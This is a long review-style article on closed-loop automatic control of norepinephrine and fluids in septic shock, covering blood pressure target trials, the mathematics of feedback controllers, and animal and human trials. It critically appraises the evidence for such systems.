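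The CLOVERS death rates come from HealthDay's *Restrictive, Liberal Fluid Strategies Yield Similar Outcomes for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (2023), and the difference in volume comes from Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*. None of the trials rules out a modest effect. For example, the range in *Early restrictive or liberal fluid management* (2023) means that the restrictive approach in CLOVERS could have prevented about four deaths per 100 patients or caused almost three. The clearest difference in ARISE FLUIDS was in fluid on the lungs, which staff reported in 24 patients in the liberal group and three in the restrictive group. The staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, so they may have looked harder for it in patients who had received more fluid.

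The amount of fluid may still matter. If extra fluid saves five patients in 100 and kills five others, a trial that compares averages will show no difference, but a doctor who could tell those patients apart would save lives. The trials left doctors to make many of these distinctions. In ARISE FLUIDS, a patient in the restrictive group could still have 250 ml if her capillary refill was slow, her lactate kept rising, her heart raced or her urine output fell. Doctors chose the blood pressure target and how to test for fluid responsiveness. A programmer who wanted to copy the restrictive strategy would have a list of reasons to consider fluid but no formula for giving it.

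Cardiac output is another possible target for automatic fluid, and the system Sasaki and colleagues built for dogs uses it. The guideline panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against adding less invasive cardiac output monitors to usual care. It does suggest testing how the patient responds to a leg raise or a small amount of fluid. The result can help a doctor decide whether to give the next dose, but it does not show what cardiac output the patient needs.

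### Aiming at blood flow

Blood flow can remain poor after the pressure reaches its target, as it did in the woman with pneumonia. An October 2026 review, *Norepinephrine in septic shock*, lists signs of poor flow, including slow clearance of lactate, mottled skin, low urine output and prolonged capillary refill time, which the fingertip test measures.

ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 made capillary refill time the target. *Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation Targeting Capillary Refill Time in Early Septic Shock* (2025) reports results for 1,467 patients in 19 countries, all within four hours of the onset of septic shock. Doctors gave half of them usual care. For the rest, they followed a protocol that used several measurements to choose between fluid, vasopressors and drugs that strengthen the heart:

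- pulse pressure, the gap between the highest and lowest pressure in each heartbeat;
- diastolic pressure, the lowest point between beats;
- tests of fluid responsiveness;
- ultrasound of the heart.

The researchers compared patients in pairs, one from each group. They looked first at deaths, then at time on vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis, and then at length of hospital stay, with the shorter time winning. The protocol group won 48.9% of pairs and the usual-care group 42.1%; the rest were ties. The win ratio, which is the first figure divided by the second, was 1.16, with a plausible range of 1.02 to 1.33. Shorter organ support accounted for 5.3 points of the 6.8-point lead and deaths for only 1.3. Doctors decide when to stop organ support, and they knew which patients were on the protocol, so this is weaker evidence than a clear fall in deaths would be.

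*Targeted Tissue Perfusion Versus Macrocirculatory-Guided Standard Care in Patients With Septic Shock* (Pettilä, Pfortmüller and colleagues, January 2026) reports a smaller and less encouraging trial, TARTARE-2S, which randomised 219 patients with raised lactate at three European hospitals. In one group, doctors targeted refill time, skin temperature and lactate, and let the MAP sit between 50 and 65 mmHg. The other group had standard pressure-based care. Patients in the first group spent a median of 23 of the next 30 days alive, with normal lactate and off drugs that support the circulation, compared with 22 days under standard care. Deaths were 24.7% in the first group and 27.8% under standard care. The trial was too small to establish that pressures below 60 are safe, and staff were checking blood flow throughout, so it would be reckless to set a pump to 55 mmHg on this evidence.

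The guidelines suggest capillary refill time only as an addition to other measures, but they cover evidence only up to June 2025, before ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 appeared. If later guidelines give it a larger role, a loop that controls only blood pressure will cover a smaller part of good care. Software connected to an arterial line could calculate pulse pressure and diastolic pressure, but someone would still have to press the patient's finger to measure capillary refill and hold the ultrasound probe.

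### What a steadier pressure can achieve

Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found more time in target with automatic control, but the target trials give little reason to expect that this will save lives by itself. In SEPSISPAM, moving the whole target by 15 mmHg had no detectable effect on survival, so smoothing out swings of a few mmHg around the same target may not have one either. This inference could be wrong, because the trials compared targets rather than steadiness, and ten minutes at 45 mmHg could do damage while barely changing the daily average pressure. Time in target mainly measures how well a controller works, so researchers need other outcomes to find out whether patients benefit.

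Lower drug exposure is a more plausible benefit. In the low-target group of the 65 Trial, 153 patients spent at least three consecutive hours above 65 mmHg without staff reducing the vasopressor. In 96 of those cases, this was mainly because staff were unaware of the trial or had other priorities. A closed loop with the right target would have started reducing the infusion within minutes. Whether using less of the drug would improve survival is uncertain, because the 65 Trial's results were inconclusive on this.

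This uncertainty also affects software that learns a dosing policy from hospital records, because its designers must define the reward it is trained to maximise. Rewarding it for keeping every patient's pressure above 65 mmHg would contradict the guideline for older patients. If the designers reward only survival, they must use ordinary records to estimate effects that randomised trials with thousands of patients could not estimate precisely.

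### Letting the doctor set the number

The designers of a pressure loop do not need to settle which target is best, because the loop can hold whatever target the doctor enters. Nurses already titrate to a target in this way. Of the 18 Edinburgh consultants whom MacKay and colleagues interviewed, 12 used 65 mmHg as their standard target, and any doubts about that number apply equally when a nurse titrates to it. Disagreement over targets is therefore a poor reason to forbid a pump from doing what a nurse does by hand.

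The 65 Trial provides some support for a fixed pressure target. Doctors in the usual-care group could consider each patient's history and signs of blood flow, yet their patients did no better than those whose staff aimed for 60–65 mmHg.

But a controller that follows its target closely will do so even when the target is a bad one. In OPTPRESS, patients assigned to the high target took a median of three hours to reach it, and 16 died before they did, compared with five in the standard group. Endo and colleagues note that some patients could not reach their target even on high doses. A controller with the same target would probably have raised norepinephrine faster than the staff did, and in those patients it would have continued to its maximum dose. Designers must also choose how quickly the controller should reach its target, and Wieruszewski and Jozwiak (2026), in *Is arterial hypotension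 the real enemy in septic shock*, point out that the guidelines make no formal recommendation on this.

Letting the doctor set the target helps much less with automatic fluid. She can enter a pressure of 65 mmHg, but the trials don't establish an equivalent fluid volume. Even if she sets the pressure carefully, software that chooses between fluid, norepinephrine and dobutamine to treat low pressure is making the disputed decision itself.

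### Patients whose target changes within hours

A doctor can set a good target only if it will stay appropriate until she next checks it. The woman with pneumonia is now on dobutamine for her weak heart. At half past three her MAP is 62 mmHg, below the ordered range, but her fingertip regains its colour in three seconds instead of five. The doctor accepts 62 for now, because more norepinephrine would make the heart pump against greater resistance. By six o'clock the patient has still passed almost no urine. Because the patient has a history of high blood pressure, the doctor tries 75 mmHg for an hour, sees no improvement and goes back to 65.

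Her target has changed three times in under four hours. A loop could have held each of those pressures, but only if someone had entered the new target. If the doctor had been called to another patient at three o'clock, the loop would have kept giving more norepinephrine to bring the pressure back above 65. A nurse with the same written order might have done the same, but she could see the patient's fingertip and would have had a reason to ring the doctor.

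Researchers are testing individual targets that combine a starting number with a rule for changing it. In the *REACT SHOCK trial protocol and analysis plan*, the target is the patient's own average blood pressure from before the illness, kept between 55 and 95 mmHg, for up to five days. The doctor can alter the target as the patient's condition changes. She can also adjust it in steps of 5 mmHg if reaching it would take more than 0.75 µg/kg/min of additional vasopressor, or if she thinks the patient is unlikely to benefit. Software could apply the dose rule unaided because the dose is available to it, but it could not judge whether the patient is likely to benefit.

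There is little evidence for this approach so far. *A pilot multicenter randomized controlled trial on individualized blood pressure targets* enrolled 37 patients. Those with individual targets spent a median of 8% of the time with blood pressure more than a fifth below their usual level, compared with 53% for those with standard targets. By 90 days, two of the 17 patients with individual targets and four of the 20 with standard targets had died, far too few deaths to show a difference. The pilot shows that staff can follow individual targets, and a pressure loop would need only that from them.

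The faster a patient's condition changes, the more often someone must review the target. In ARISE FLUIDS, staff reassessed patients at least hourly for the first six hours, and a doctor or nurse could reasonably be required to confirm a loop's target just as often in early septic shock. A patient who is steadily coming off norepinephrine needs fewer reviews, so a loop is easier to justify at that stage than in the first hours of shock.

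## How feedback controllers adjust vasopressors and fluids

After a doctor enters a target blood pressure, the controller converts each pressure reading into a pump rate. For one drug, a single line of arithmetic is enough to do this, and it can hold an anaesthetised animal's blood pressure steady for hours. The method is more likely to fail when the response to the drug changes or when a second control loop gives fluid at the same time.

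### The proportional-integral rule

Many vasopressor controllers use a version of this rule:

u = u₀ + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt

Here u is the infusion rate, u₀ is the starting rate, and e is the error, the target pressure minus the measured pressure. The proportional term, Kp·e, depends on the current error, and the integral term, Ki·∫e dt, depends on the error that has built up since the start. The gains, Kp and Ki, determine how strongly the controller reacts.

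The numbers in this example are illustrative, not clinical settings. The target is 65 mmHg and the MAP is 58 mmHg, so the error is 7 mmHg. The starting rate is 0.10 µg/kg/min, Kp is 0.005 and Ki is 0.001, with time in minutes. The proportional term immediately adds 7 × 0.005 = 0.035 µg/kg/min. If the MAP is still 58 mmHg after one minute, the integral term has added another 7 × 0.001 = 0.007, and the rate is 0.142 µg/kg/min. For a 70 kg patient, the rate has risen from 7 to about 10 µg/min.

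The proportional term cannot bring the pressure to the target alone, because it shrinks as the pressure rises. If each extra 0.01 µg/kg/min raised this patient's pressure by 1 mmHg, the pressure would settle at about 60 mmHg with only the proportional term. The integral term supplies the missing dose because it keeps growing until the error is gone.

Because the integral term accumulates past error, it can also keep the dose too high after the pressure recovers, a problem called integral windup. Suppose the pump has reached its maximum rate and the pressure stays 15 mmHg below the target for ten minutes. The integral term grows by 0.15 µg/kg/min, which the pump cannot deliver. If the pressure then rises to 5 mmHg above the target and stays there, the integral term takes 30 minutes to lose that excess. Engineers usually prevent windup by making the controller stop adding up the error while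 the pump is at its limit.

Some controllers, called PID controllers, add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the pressure is changing. This term can slow the infusion before the pressure overshoots, but it also reacts to noise in the signal. Felippe and colleagues describe a system for obstetric anaesthesia that became less accurate when its developers made it respond to pressure trends from a noisy finger sensor.

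Designers can also make a controller react more strongly to low pressure than to high pressure. *Computer-controlled closed-loop norepinephrine infusion system for automated control of mean arterial pressure* tested such a PID controller in dogs. The controller treated a pressure 10 mmHg below target as if it were about 20 below, but made no such adjustment for pressures above target.

### Why delay and sensitivity cause swings

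A change in the pump rate takes time to affect blood pressure because the new dose must travel along the tubing and through the blood before the vessels tighten. Felippe and colleagues put the delay at three to five minutes for norepinephrine. Slow flow through the tubing lengthens this delay, so staff in *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* diluted the drug enough to start the pump above 2 ml an hour.

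*Scaled Small-Gain Approach to Robust Control of LPV Systems* (2020) models the response to a vasopressor with three quantities. A simple equation of this type is:

T·dx/dt + x = K·u(t − τ)

In this equation x is the rise in MAP above its untreated level, K is the patient's sensitivity to the drug, τ is the delay before the drug reaches the circulation, and T determines how gradually the effect then builds up. K, τ and T can differ between patients and change in the same patient over time. In *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers*, Berard, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found that the size and speed of the pressure response to norepinephrine varied significantly among seven pigs that had lost blood.

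The table shows what the illustrative controller would do in three hypothetical patients who differ only in sensitivity. In this example, the controller updates the rate once a minute, and each change takes full effect after exactly three minutes.

| Minutes after start | MAP if 0.01 µg/kg/min adds 1 mmHg | MAP if it adds 2 mmHg | MAP if it adds 3 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 62 | 65 | 69 |
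| 5 | 63 | 68 | 73 |
| 8 | 62 | 59 | 50 |
| 11 | 63 | 69 | 87 |

In the patient least sensitive to the drug, blood pressure rises slowly towards 65 mmHg. In the second patient, the pressure is on target at three minutes, then rises to 68 mmHg as the increases in dose made at one and two minutes take effect. The controller then cuts the dose, but the cut also takes three minutes to take effect. In the most sensitive patient, the swings in pressure grow until something stops the loop.

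Real responses build up gradually, which softens the swings, and designers limit how much the infusion rate can change in one step. Lower gains also reduce the swings, but then the least sensitive patient spends even longer below target. Sensitivity can change during treatment too, for example when vasopressin starts to work, so gains that suited a patient may be too high an hour later.

In *Delay-Dependent Output-Feedback Control for Blood Pressure Regulation Using LPV Techniques*, Tasoujian, Grigoriadis and Franchek (2019) address this by letting the controller's settings vary with the patient's estimated response and delay, though they tested it only in simulation. *Closed-loop regulation of arterial pressure after acute brain death* assumes that simpler methods are enough, at least in pigs: a basic estimate of the response and a controller that tolerates errors in that estimate.

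### How engineers score a controller

Most of the animal studies use a set of measures that researchers originally developed for computer-controlled drug pumps. They begin with the performance error for each reading:

PE = 100 × (measured value − target) ÷ target

The median of these errors shows whether the pressure is usually above or below the target. The median absolute performance error shows how far a typical reading is from the target, regardless of sign. At a target of 70 mmHg, an absolute error of 4% is 2.8 mmHg. Wobble measures how much the errors vary around their median, and divergence shows whether they grow or shrink over time.

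The median error can be small even when blood pressure is dangerously low for a short time. If the target is 65 mmHg and the pressure is 66 mmHg for 50 minutes and 45 mmHg for ten, the median absolute error for that hour is only 1.5%. Studies therefore also need to report the time spent below a safe pressure and the lowest pressure reached.

### Fuzzy, rule-based and predictive controllers

Fuzzy logic replaces the formula with graded rules. A pressure of 62 mmHg might count as partly "low" and partly "on target", and the controller blends the actions assigned to each label. Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, built a fuzzy controller with five rules. It raises the norepinephrine rate only if the pressure is low and not already rising, and it holds the rate while the pressure climbs. Clinicians can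 read and dispute such rules more easily than a pair of gains. The controller in the one trial of patients with septic shock also used fuzzy logic.

A rule-based controller uses fixed thresholds. In one pig experiment, the software both gave fluid and raised norepinephrine when MAP fell below 50 mmHg. Between 50 and 59 mmHg, it first gave a small test dose of fluid. If MAP then rose by at least 5 mmHg, it favoured more fluid; otherwise it favoured norepinephrine. This resembles a doctor's reasoning, but a rise in pressure is an unreliable sign that cardiac output has risen, and clinicians cannot undo a dose of fluid as they can a passive leg raise.

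Model-predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast the effect of many possible infusion plans. The controller chooses the best plan, carries out only its first step, takes a new reading and starts again. Estiri and Mirinejad (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Modeling and Stochastic Radial Basis Function Predictive Control*, designed a version for giving fluid after blood loss. It looks two minutes ahead and requires a 95% chance that MAP will stay above 60 mmHg:

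predicted MAP − 1.645 × σ ≥ 60

The symbol σ stands for the standard deviation of the forecast, and a larger σ produces a wider margin. If σ is 4 mmHg, the controller must aim for a predicted pressure of at least 66.6 mmHg.

Estiri and Mirinejad trained the controller's model on data from 14 sheep and tested the controller on simulated patients. In the hardest of four simulated bleeds, a predictive controller without the safety margin left MAP below 60 mmHg for 64.2% of the time after it was switched on. Adding the margin lowered this to 24.7%, and the full method, which also described the infusion plan more compactly, lowered it to 0.1%. The full method generally gave more fluid than the version without a margin.

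When it is unclear how a bleeding patient will respond to treatment, giving extra fluid is sensible. In septic shock it could be the wrong choice, because the patients whose responses are hardest to predict include those whose hearts cannot use more fluid. A predictive controller for sepsis would need to forecast both low blood pressure and harm from fluid, and to limit both.

### From three measurements to three infusions

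Sasaki and colleagues did not connect pressure directly to norepinephrine in their 2026 dog experiment. Their software first estimated why the pressure was low. It used three continuous measurements: MAP, central venous pressure, and cardiac output estimated from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery of the leg. It then worked through these steps:

1. It calculated vascular resistance by rearranging the pressure equation: resistance = (MAP − central venous pressure) ÷ cardiac output.
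2. From cardiac output and central venous pressure, it estimated the stressed blood volume. This is the part of the blood that stretches the vessels and pushes blood back to the heart; the rest only fills them.
3. It estimated how strongly the heart responds to filling.
4. Once a minute, it calculated the resistance and stressed volume that would produce the chosen pressure and cardiac output, given the heart's current response.
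5. A proportional-integral controller adjusted norepinephrine to correct the resistance.
6. A simple switch ran fluid at 800 ml an hour whenever the stressed volume was at or below its target, and turned it off otherwise.

The dogs weighed about 10 kg, so the fluid rate was high, equivalent by weight to 5.6 litres an hour for a 70 kg person.

A separate set of rules set the vasopressin dose every five minutes. The pump started vasopressin at 0.04 units a minute once norepinephrine exceeded 1 µg/kg/min. The software reduced it in steps when norepinephrine fell below 0.5 µg/kg/min and MAP was no more than 5 mmHg below target. The gap between the two thresholds prevents vasopressin from switching on and off when norepinephrine hovers around a single value.

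In the eight dogs, MAP took a median of 3.8 minutes to reach 65 mmHg. From ten minutes to the end of the hour, the median absolute error was 4.0% for pressure and 3.5% for estimated cardiac output. Five dogs were receiving vasopressin at five minutes. In the 20 minutes after vasopressin began, the typical norepinephrine rate fell from 1.33 to 0.69 µg/kg/min while pressure held steady. The dogs were also receiving fluid, so vasopressin may not account for the whole fall. When the researchers switched the system off after an hour, pressure and cardiac output dropped abruptly, which confirms the infusions had been supporting them.

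One dog's blood pressure and norepinephrine infusion rate oscillated slightly. The researchers had tuned the controller to the average dog, so some oscillation is to be expected in animals that differ from the average.

### When the cardiac output reading is wrong

The system depends on an estimate of cardiac output, which Sasaki and colleagues calibrated against the aortic flow probe only once in each dog. Over the next 70 minutes, most estimates fell between 14% below and 33% above the true value, as a percentage of average output. The researchers acknowledge that this is not accurate enough by conventional standards.

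A wrong reading shifts treatment from one infusion to the other. Suppose a dog has a MAP of 70 mmHg, a central venous pressure of 5 mmHg and a true cardiac output of 130 ml/min/kg, all close to where they should be. Its vascular resistance is (70 − 5) ÷ 130 = 0.50.

If the monitor reads 20% low, at 104, the calculated resistance is 0.63 and the estimated blood volume is too small. The software then reduces norepinephrine and gives fluid that the dog does not need. If the monitor reads 20% high, at 156, the calculated resistance is 0.42 and the blood volume appears sufficient, so the software raises norepinephrine and withholds fluid. In both cases, the displayed pressure and cardiac output may settle on target even though the dog is receiving the wrong balance of fluid and vasopressor.

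The estimate tended to be too low when true output was low. A failing heart has a low output, so the error would lead the controller to give extra fluid to the patients who tolerate it worst. Even with a perfect monitor, if the heart responds weakly to filling, the calculation in step 4 calls for more blood volume to reach the same cardiac output. Sasaki and colleagues say that a version for septic shock would also need to control a drug that strengthens the heart, such as dobutamine.

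The monitor was better at tracking the direction of large changes, agreeing with the flow probe 88% of the time. That figure excludes 91% of the comparisons because the changes were too small to count. The loop held the estimate almost constant, so the experiment offered few chances to test how well the monitor tracks change.

### Earlier dogs, rats and pigs

The 2026 system builds on one described in *Computer-controlled closed-loop drug infusion system for automated hemodynamic resuscitation in endotoxin-induced shock* (Uemura, Kawada and colleagues, 2017). The earlier system used the same basic method without vasopressin, and the researchers tested it for four hours on eight larger dogs. In both experiments, the researchers caused shock with endotoxin, a toxin from bacterial cell walls, and aimed for a MAP of 70 mmHg.

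| Median result | Dogs, 2017 | Dogs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP in shock | 43 mmHg | 52 mmHg |
| Time to reach 65 mmHg | 29 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Absolute error for MAP | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Period used for the error | Hours 1 to 4 | Minutes 10 to 60 |
| Fluid given | 77 ml/kg in 4 hours | 26 ml/kg in 1 hour |
| Lactate, before and after | 3.0 and 3.2 mmol/L | 4.0 and 2.9 mmol/L |

The older system has the better error score partly because the researchers excluded the first hour, when pressure was furthest from target. One of its dogs took 131 minutes to reach 65 mmHg. The scores also don't reflect lactate, which did not fall in 2017 even though the system restored pressure and cardiac output almost perfectly. Uemura and colleagues suggest that lactate may need more than four hours to fall, but blood flow in the small vessels may also have remained impaired despite good control of the large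 ones.

The fluid total is equally concerning, because 77 ml/kg in four hours would be 5.4 litres for a 70 kg person. The dogs' stressed blood volume rose by only about a third of the volume given, and Uemura and colleagues think much of the rest leaked out through damaged vessels. A controller that replaces leaked fluid will keep giving more until the leak stops, unless someone has set a limit on the total.

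The fluid loop also interfered with the norepinephrine loop. Fluid thins the blood, which lowers vascular resistance, so the controller had to raise the norepinephrine dose to restore it. Uemura and colleagues warn that the dose could keep climbing without limit in an animal that barely responded to norepinephrine, though they did not see this in their dogs.

Libert, Chenegros and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of closed-loop resuscitation of haemorrhagic shock*, used systolic pressure, the peak pressure in each heartbeat, to control both fluid and norepinephrine in rats that had lost blood. In preliminary experiments with two independent loops, the pressure oscillated strongly because each loop responded to changes the other had caused. The researchers solved this by linking the two treatments, so that the volume of fluid already given set an upper limit on the norepinephrine rate.

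The main experiment also compared automatic control with a doctor. When giving both fluid and norepinephrine, the linked controller reached the target range in a median of 160 seconds, compared with 434 seconds for the doctor. It then kept the pressure in range 74% of the time, compared with 60% for the doctor, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a demanding comparison because the doctor had no other tasks. However, it provides little evidence about sepsis, because a bleeding animal needs its volume replaced and its vessels are usually already constricted.

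With fluid alone, a proportional-integral controller kept the rats in range 81% of the time and a fuzzy controller 65%. The difference among the groups could be due to chance, and the fuzzy controller received a new pressure value only once a minute, while the other received a continuous signal, so these results do not establish that fuzzy logic is worse.

In the pig experiment with fixed rules, the researchers caused a different injury by removing blood and then blocking the aorta for half an hour. The five pigs in the analysis typically had a blood pressure between 60 and 70 mmHg for 77% of the next four and a quarter hours. But in the unstable first hour, the part that most resembles early septic shock, their pressure was below 60 mmHg for almost half the time.

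### Bench tests with a mechanical circulation

Animal experiments are slow and expensive, so developers also test controllers on simulated patients. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains that varying a model's settings can help show which kinds of patient a controller may be safe for. The results depend on how much the simulated patients vary. According to the *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018*, a controller by Rinehart and coworkers kept blood pressure in 250 simulated cases within 5 mmHg of target 99.5% of the time when the patients' condition was stable, and 88.6% of the time when it was not.

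Berard and colleagues at the US Army Institute of Surgical Research built a physical stand-in for a patient. A pump pushes fluid around a loop of tubing, and a monitor reads the pressure. When the controller orders a dose of norepinephrine, the rig tightens a motorized valve instead of delivering the drug. This raises the pressure by the average amount that the same dose produced in pigs. Other pumps add or remove fluid to imitate treatment and bleeding. The hardware introduces some of the noise and mechanical delay that a computer-simulated patient lacks.

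In a first test of two simple controllers, Berard and colleagues switched a separate automatic fluid controller on and off. With the fluid controller on, the average overshoot rose from 1.4% to 3.2% of the target pressure. The increase is small, but it shows the same problem of interacting loops that appeared in the rats.

Lopez and colleagues then used the rig to compare five types of controller, each with a cautious and an aggressive setting. The simulated patient started at a MAP of 35, 45 or 55 mmHg and bled slowly for 30 minutes, and the target was 65 mmHg. The three controllers with the best overall scores all used the cautious setting.

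The most useful result is that one controller's performance depended heavily on the starting pressure. The aggressive version of the five-rule fuzzy controller had the best overall score of all ten when the pressure started at 35 mmHg, but the worst when only the starting pressure was changed, to 55 mmHg. It scored worst from 55 mmHg because it overshot the target by 21%, reaching about 79 mmHg, and spent only 5% of the half hour within 5 mmHg of the target. By contrast, one cautious controller never reached the target from 35 mmHg.

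The exact ranking means less because Lopez and colleagues ran each test once, and several controllers differed by less than 1 mmHg, which would not matter to a patient. The top-ranked controller, a fuzzy controller, had also learned its settings from pig data, and the team appears to have used recordings from the same pigs to build the rig. That would give it an advantage it would not have with an unfamiliar patient.

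### What the animals and the rig leave out

None of these experiments included an infection that was still spreading. Endotoxin causes a sudden collapse, but an infected patient may improve with antibiotics or worsen because an abscess needs draining. Uemura and colleagues also note that steroids and drugs that block an inflammatory signal worked in endotoxin-treated animals but failed in clinical trials.

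Endotoxin also did not significantly lower the dogs' vascular resistance in either experiment, although low resistance is a central feature of septic shock. Their blood pressure fell mainly because the veins held more blood and less of it returned to the heart. The experiments therefore did not test the norepinephrine loop against the severe, lasting dilation that it is meant to treat in people.

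The dogs in the 2026 experiment were about a year old and otherwise healthy. Patients with septic shock are often elderly, with stiff arteries, damaged kidneys or long-standing high blood pressure, all of which can change how they respond to a given dose. Sasaki and colleagues saw no sign that their dogs' hearts had weakened, so the experiment could not test how the system responds when the heart fails. The bench rig has no heart muscle or organs, and Berard and colleagues say its vasopressor response does not apply to septic shock.

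These animal experiments were also short. The longest controlled blood pressure for little more than four hours, under anaesthesia. Over several days, a patient may wake from sedation, start dialysis or catch a second infection, and each of these may change her sensitivity to norepinephrine. Sasaki and colleagues call for tests lasting at least one to two days.

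## Trials of automatic vasopressor control in patients

*Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* (Merouani, Guignard and colleagues, 2008) compared a fuzzy controller with doctors' own dosing. It still appears to be the only randomised trial of automatic vasopressors devoted to septic shock. Patients spent a median of more than a day on automatic control, whereas the animals spent only hours. Patients on the controller came off norepinephrine in about half the time, but automation may not have been the reason.

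### How the septic shock trial worked

Between December 2004 and January 2006, the researchers enrolled 39 adults in a 16-bed intensive care unit at Avicenne Hospital, near Paris. All were sedated, on ventilators, and had already needed norepinephrine for at least 6 hours but less than 24, so the trial did not cover the first hours of treatment. Doctors adjusted norepinephrine at their own discretion for 20 patients, and a computer connected to the monitor and the syringe pump adjusted it for the other 19. The MAP target was 65–75 mmHg in both groups.

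The computer read the MAP every ten seconds. After seven minutes it took the median of the 42 readings, so a brief disturbance, such as a nurse drawing blood from the arterial line, would not change the dose. It then applied graded rules to the pressure and its recent change, and raised or lowered the infusion rate by 1% to 20%.

Suppose the woman with pneumonia has improved by the next morning. She is receiving 20 µg/min of vasopressor, and her MAP is 74 mmHg and rising. A fuzzy controller might treat 74 as mostly high and partly on target, and cut the rate by 15%, to 17 µg/min. If her pressure were falling through 74 instead, it might cut the rate by only 5%. Each change is a percentage of the current rate, so patients on high doses get larger changes, which suits people whose vessels respond weakly to the drug.

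The largest changes needed human approval. If the computer proposed two 20% steps in a row while the rate was above 1 mg an hour, an alarm sounded and a member of the medical team had to examine the patient and approve or reject the change. Doctors could also take over at any time. The average patient in the automatic group started at roughly 3.4 mg an hour, so this rule applied to many of them at first. Merouani and colleagues do not report how often the alarm sounded or how often doctors took over, which makes it hard to judge how much of the dosing was automatic.

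| Outcome | Automatic control (19 patients) | Doctors' discretion (20 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time on norepinephrine | 28.5 hours | 57.5 hours |
| Range for the middle half of patients | 20.5–42 hours | 43.7–117.5 hours |
| Median total norepinephrine | 0.6 mg/kg | 1.4 mg/kg |
| Median time on a ventilator | 15 days | 20 days |
| Median days out of intensive care by day 28 | 3 | 7 |
| Dead at 28 days | 7 (37%) | 7 (35%) |

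Only the differences in time on norepinephrine and total dose were statistically significant. The paper gives the total dose in micrograms per kilogram, but the unit is almost certainly milligrams, because patients would have received that many micrograms within minutes at their starting rates. With 14 deaths in all, the true effect on survival could range from about 30 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 30 more.

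### Why the patients came off the drug sooner

Merouani and colleagues credit the controller, suggesting that by limiting exposure to norepinephrine it may have preserved the receptors through which the drug works, since cells exposed to norepinephrine for a day or two lose many of them. The trial did not measure receptors, and the doses give this idea little support. Dividing the median total by the median duration gives an average of about 0.35 µg/kg/min under automatic control and 0.41 under the doctors. This crude calculation implies that the automatic group received less norepinephrine mainly because they stopped it earlier.

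A simpler explanation is that the computer reconsidered the dose about 200 times a day, far more often than the doctors did. The unit had no protocol that let nurses reduce norepinephrine on their own, so patients ready for a lower dose had to wait for a doctor. In the 65 Trial, too, staff often left a vasopressor running for hours after the pressure had passed its target. A written rule for nurses, such as cutting the rate by a tenth every half hour while the MAP stays above 70 mmHg, might have achieved much of the same saving without software. This trial cannot show whether it would have, because no group followed such a rule.

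The two groups may also have had different blood pressures. Merouani and colleagues do not report the average MAP or the time in range for each group, only that episodes below 55 mmHg were about as frequent in both. If the doctors let the pressure drift into the high 70s, as it did in Edinburgh, while the controller held it near 70, part of the gain came from accepting a lower pressure, which a nurse could also do.

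The staff knew which patients were on the controller, although the researchers did not tell the doctors which outcomes they were measuring. This lack of full blinding matters more than usual because the main outcome depended on the dose. The researchers counted shock as over when norepinephrine fell to 0.1 mg an hour or less, so the doctors decided when that happened in one group and the software decided in the other. Merouani and colleagues do not mention whether anyone had to restart the drug.

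The controller also changed the dose too often. In the one example that Merouani and colleagues plotted, the infusion rate and the pressure rose and fell in slow waves. They found that pressure peaked about 15 minutes after the infusion rate, so the computer had usually changed the dose twice before the first change took full effect. They think the waves may suit a short-acting drug, but delayed feedback produces the same pattern in any controller that reacts too soon. They recommend 15 minutes between changes in future studies.

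### Five more trials from one group of developers

The Avicenne trial is one of six trials in the July 2026 review by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues. The other five tested automatic control of norepinephrine during surgery, after surgery, or after brain injury.

| Patients | Automatic and manual groups | Length of automatic control |
|---|---|---|
| After high-risk abdominal surgery, in intensive care | 26 and 27 | 2 hours |
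| Septic shock, in intensive care | 19 and 20 | Until norepinephrine stopped |
| During abdominal or orthopaedic surgery | 19 and 19 | The operation |
| After heart surgery, in intensive care | 20 and 17 | 2 hours |
| During abdominal surgery | 15 and 15 | The operation |
| Severe brain injury, in intensive care | 6 and 12 | 4 hours |

The table by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues lists four trials in intensive care, with 147 of the 215 patients, although they write that there was only one. The evidence lacks patients with sepsis.

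In the pooled results, automatic control increased time in range by 34 percentage points (plausible range 20 to 47), or about 40 minutes in every two hours. Patients also spent 18 points less time with low pressure, or about 22 minutes in every two hours. Time with high pressure fell by 10 points, but this could be due to chance, and the total norepinephrine dose did not clearly differ. The size of the benefit varied a good deal between trials, partly because some defined low pressure as a MAP below 65 mmHg and others as a MAP more than 10% below the patient's usual level.

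There is much less evidence on harm. Three trials reported major adverse events, and the pooled estimate is compatible with anything from an 85% reduction to more than a tripling. For minor events, the range is from about half as many to two and a half times as many. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues nevertheless rate their certainty as moderate for major events and high for minor ones, which seems too high for ranges this wide. Their moderate rating for the blood pressure results is easier to accept.

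The review gives little weight to who ran the trials. The anaesthesiologists Joseph Rinehart and Maxime Cannesson co-authored all five trials behind the pooled pressure results. Kato (2023), writing for the University of California, Irvine, describes them as the founders of Perceptive Medical, a company developing an automatic vasopressor pump. A second 2026 meta-analysis, cited by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues, covers eight trials and 640 patients and reaches similar conclusions, but Rinehart also co-authored it, and many of its patients were women having caesarean sections. No independent team has yet confirmed that the improvement is this large, although developers usually run the first trials of a device, and the pressure readings came from monitors rather than from anyone's judgement.

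### Two hours after abdominal surgery

*Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* (Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the six trials. The 53 patients had undergone major abdominal or urological surgery at two French hospitals, and 40 of them had received a liver transplant. They arrived in intensive care still sedated and on a ventilator. Fifteen minutes after each patient arrived, either a nurse or the controller began adjusting norepinephrine to keep the MAP between 80 and 90 mmHg. Staff gave fluid by the same method in both groups, using a monitor that estimates how much blood the heart pumps with each beat.

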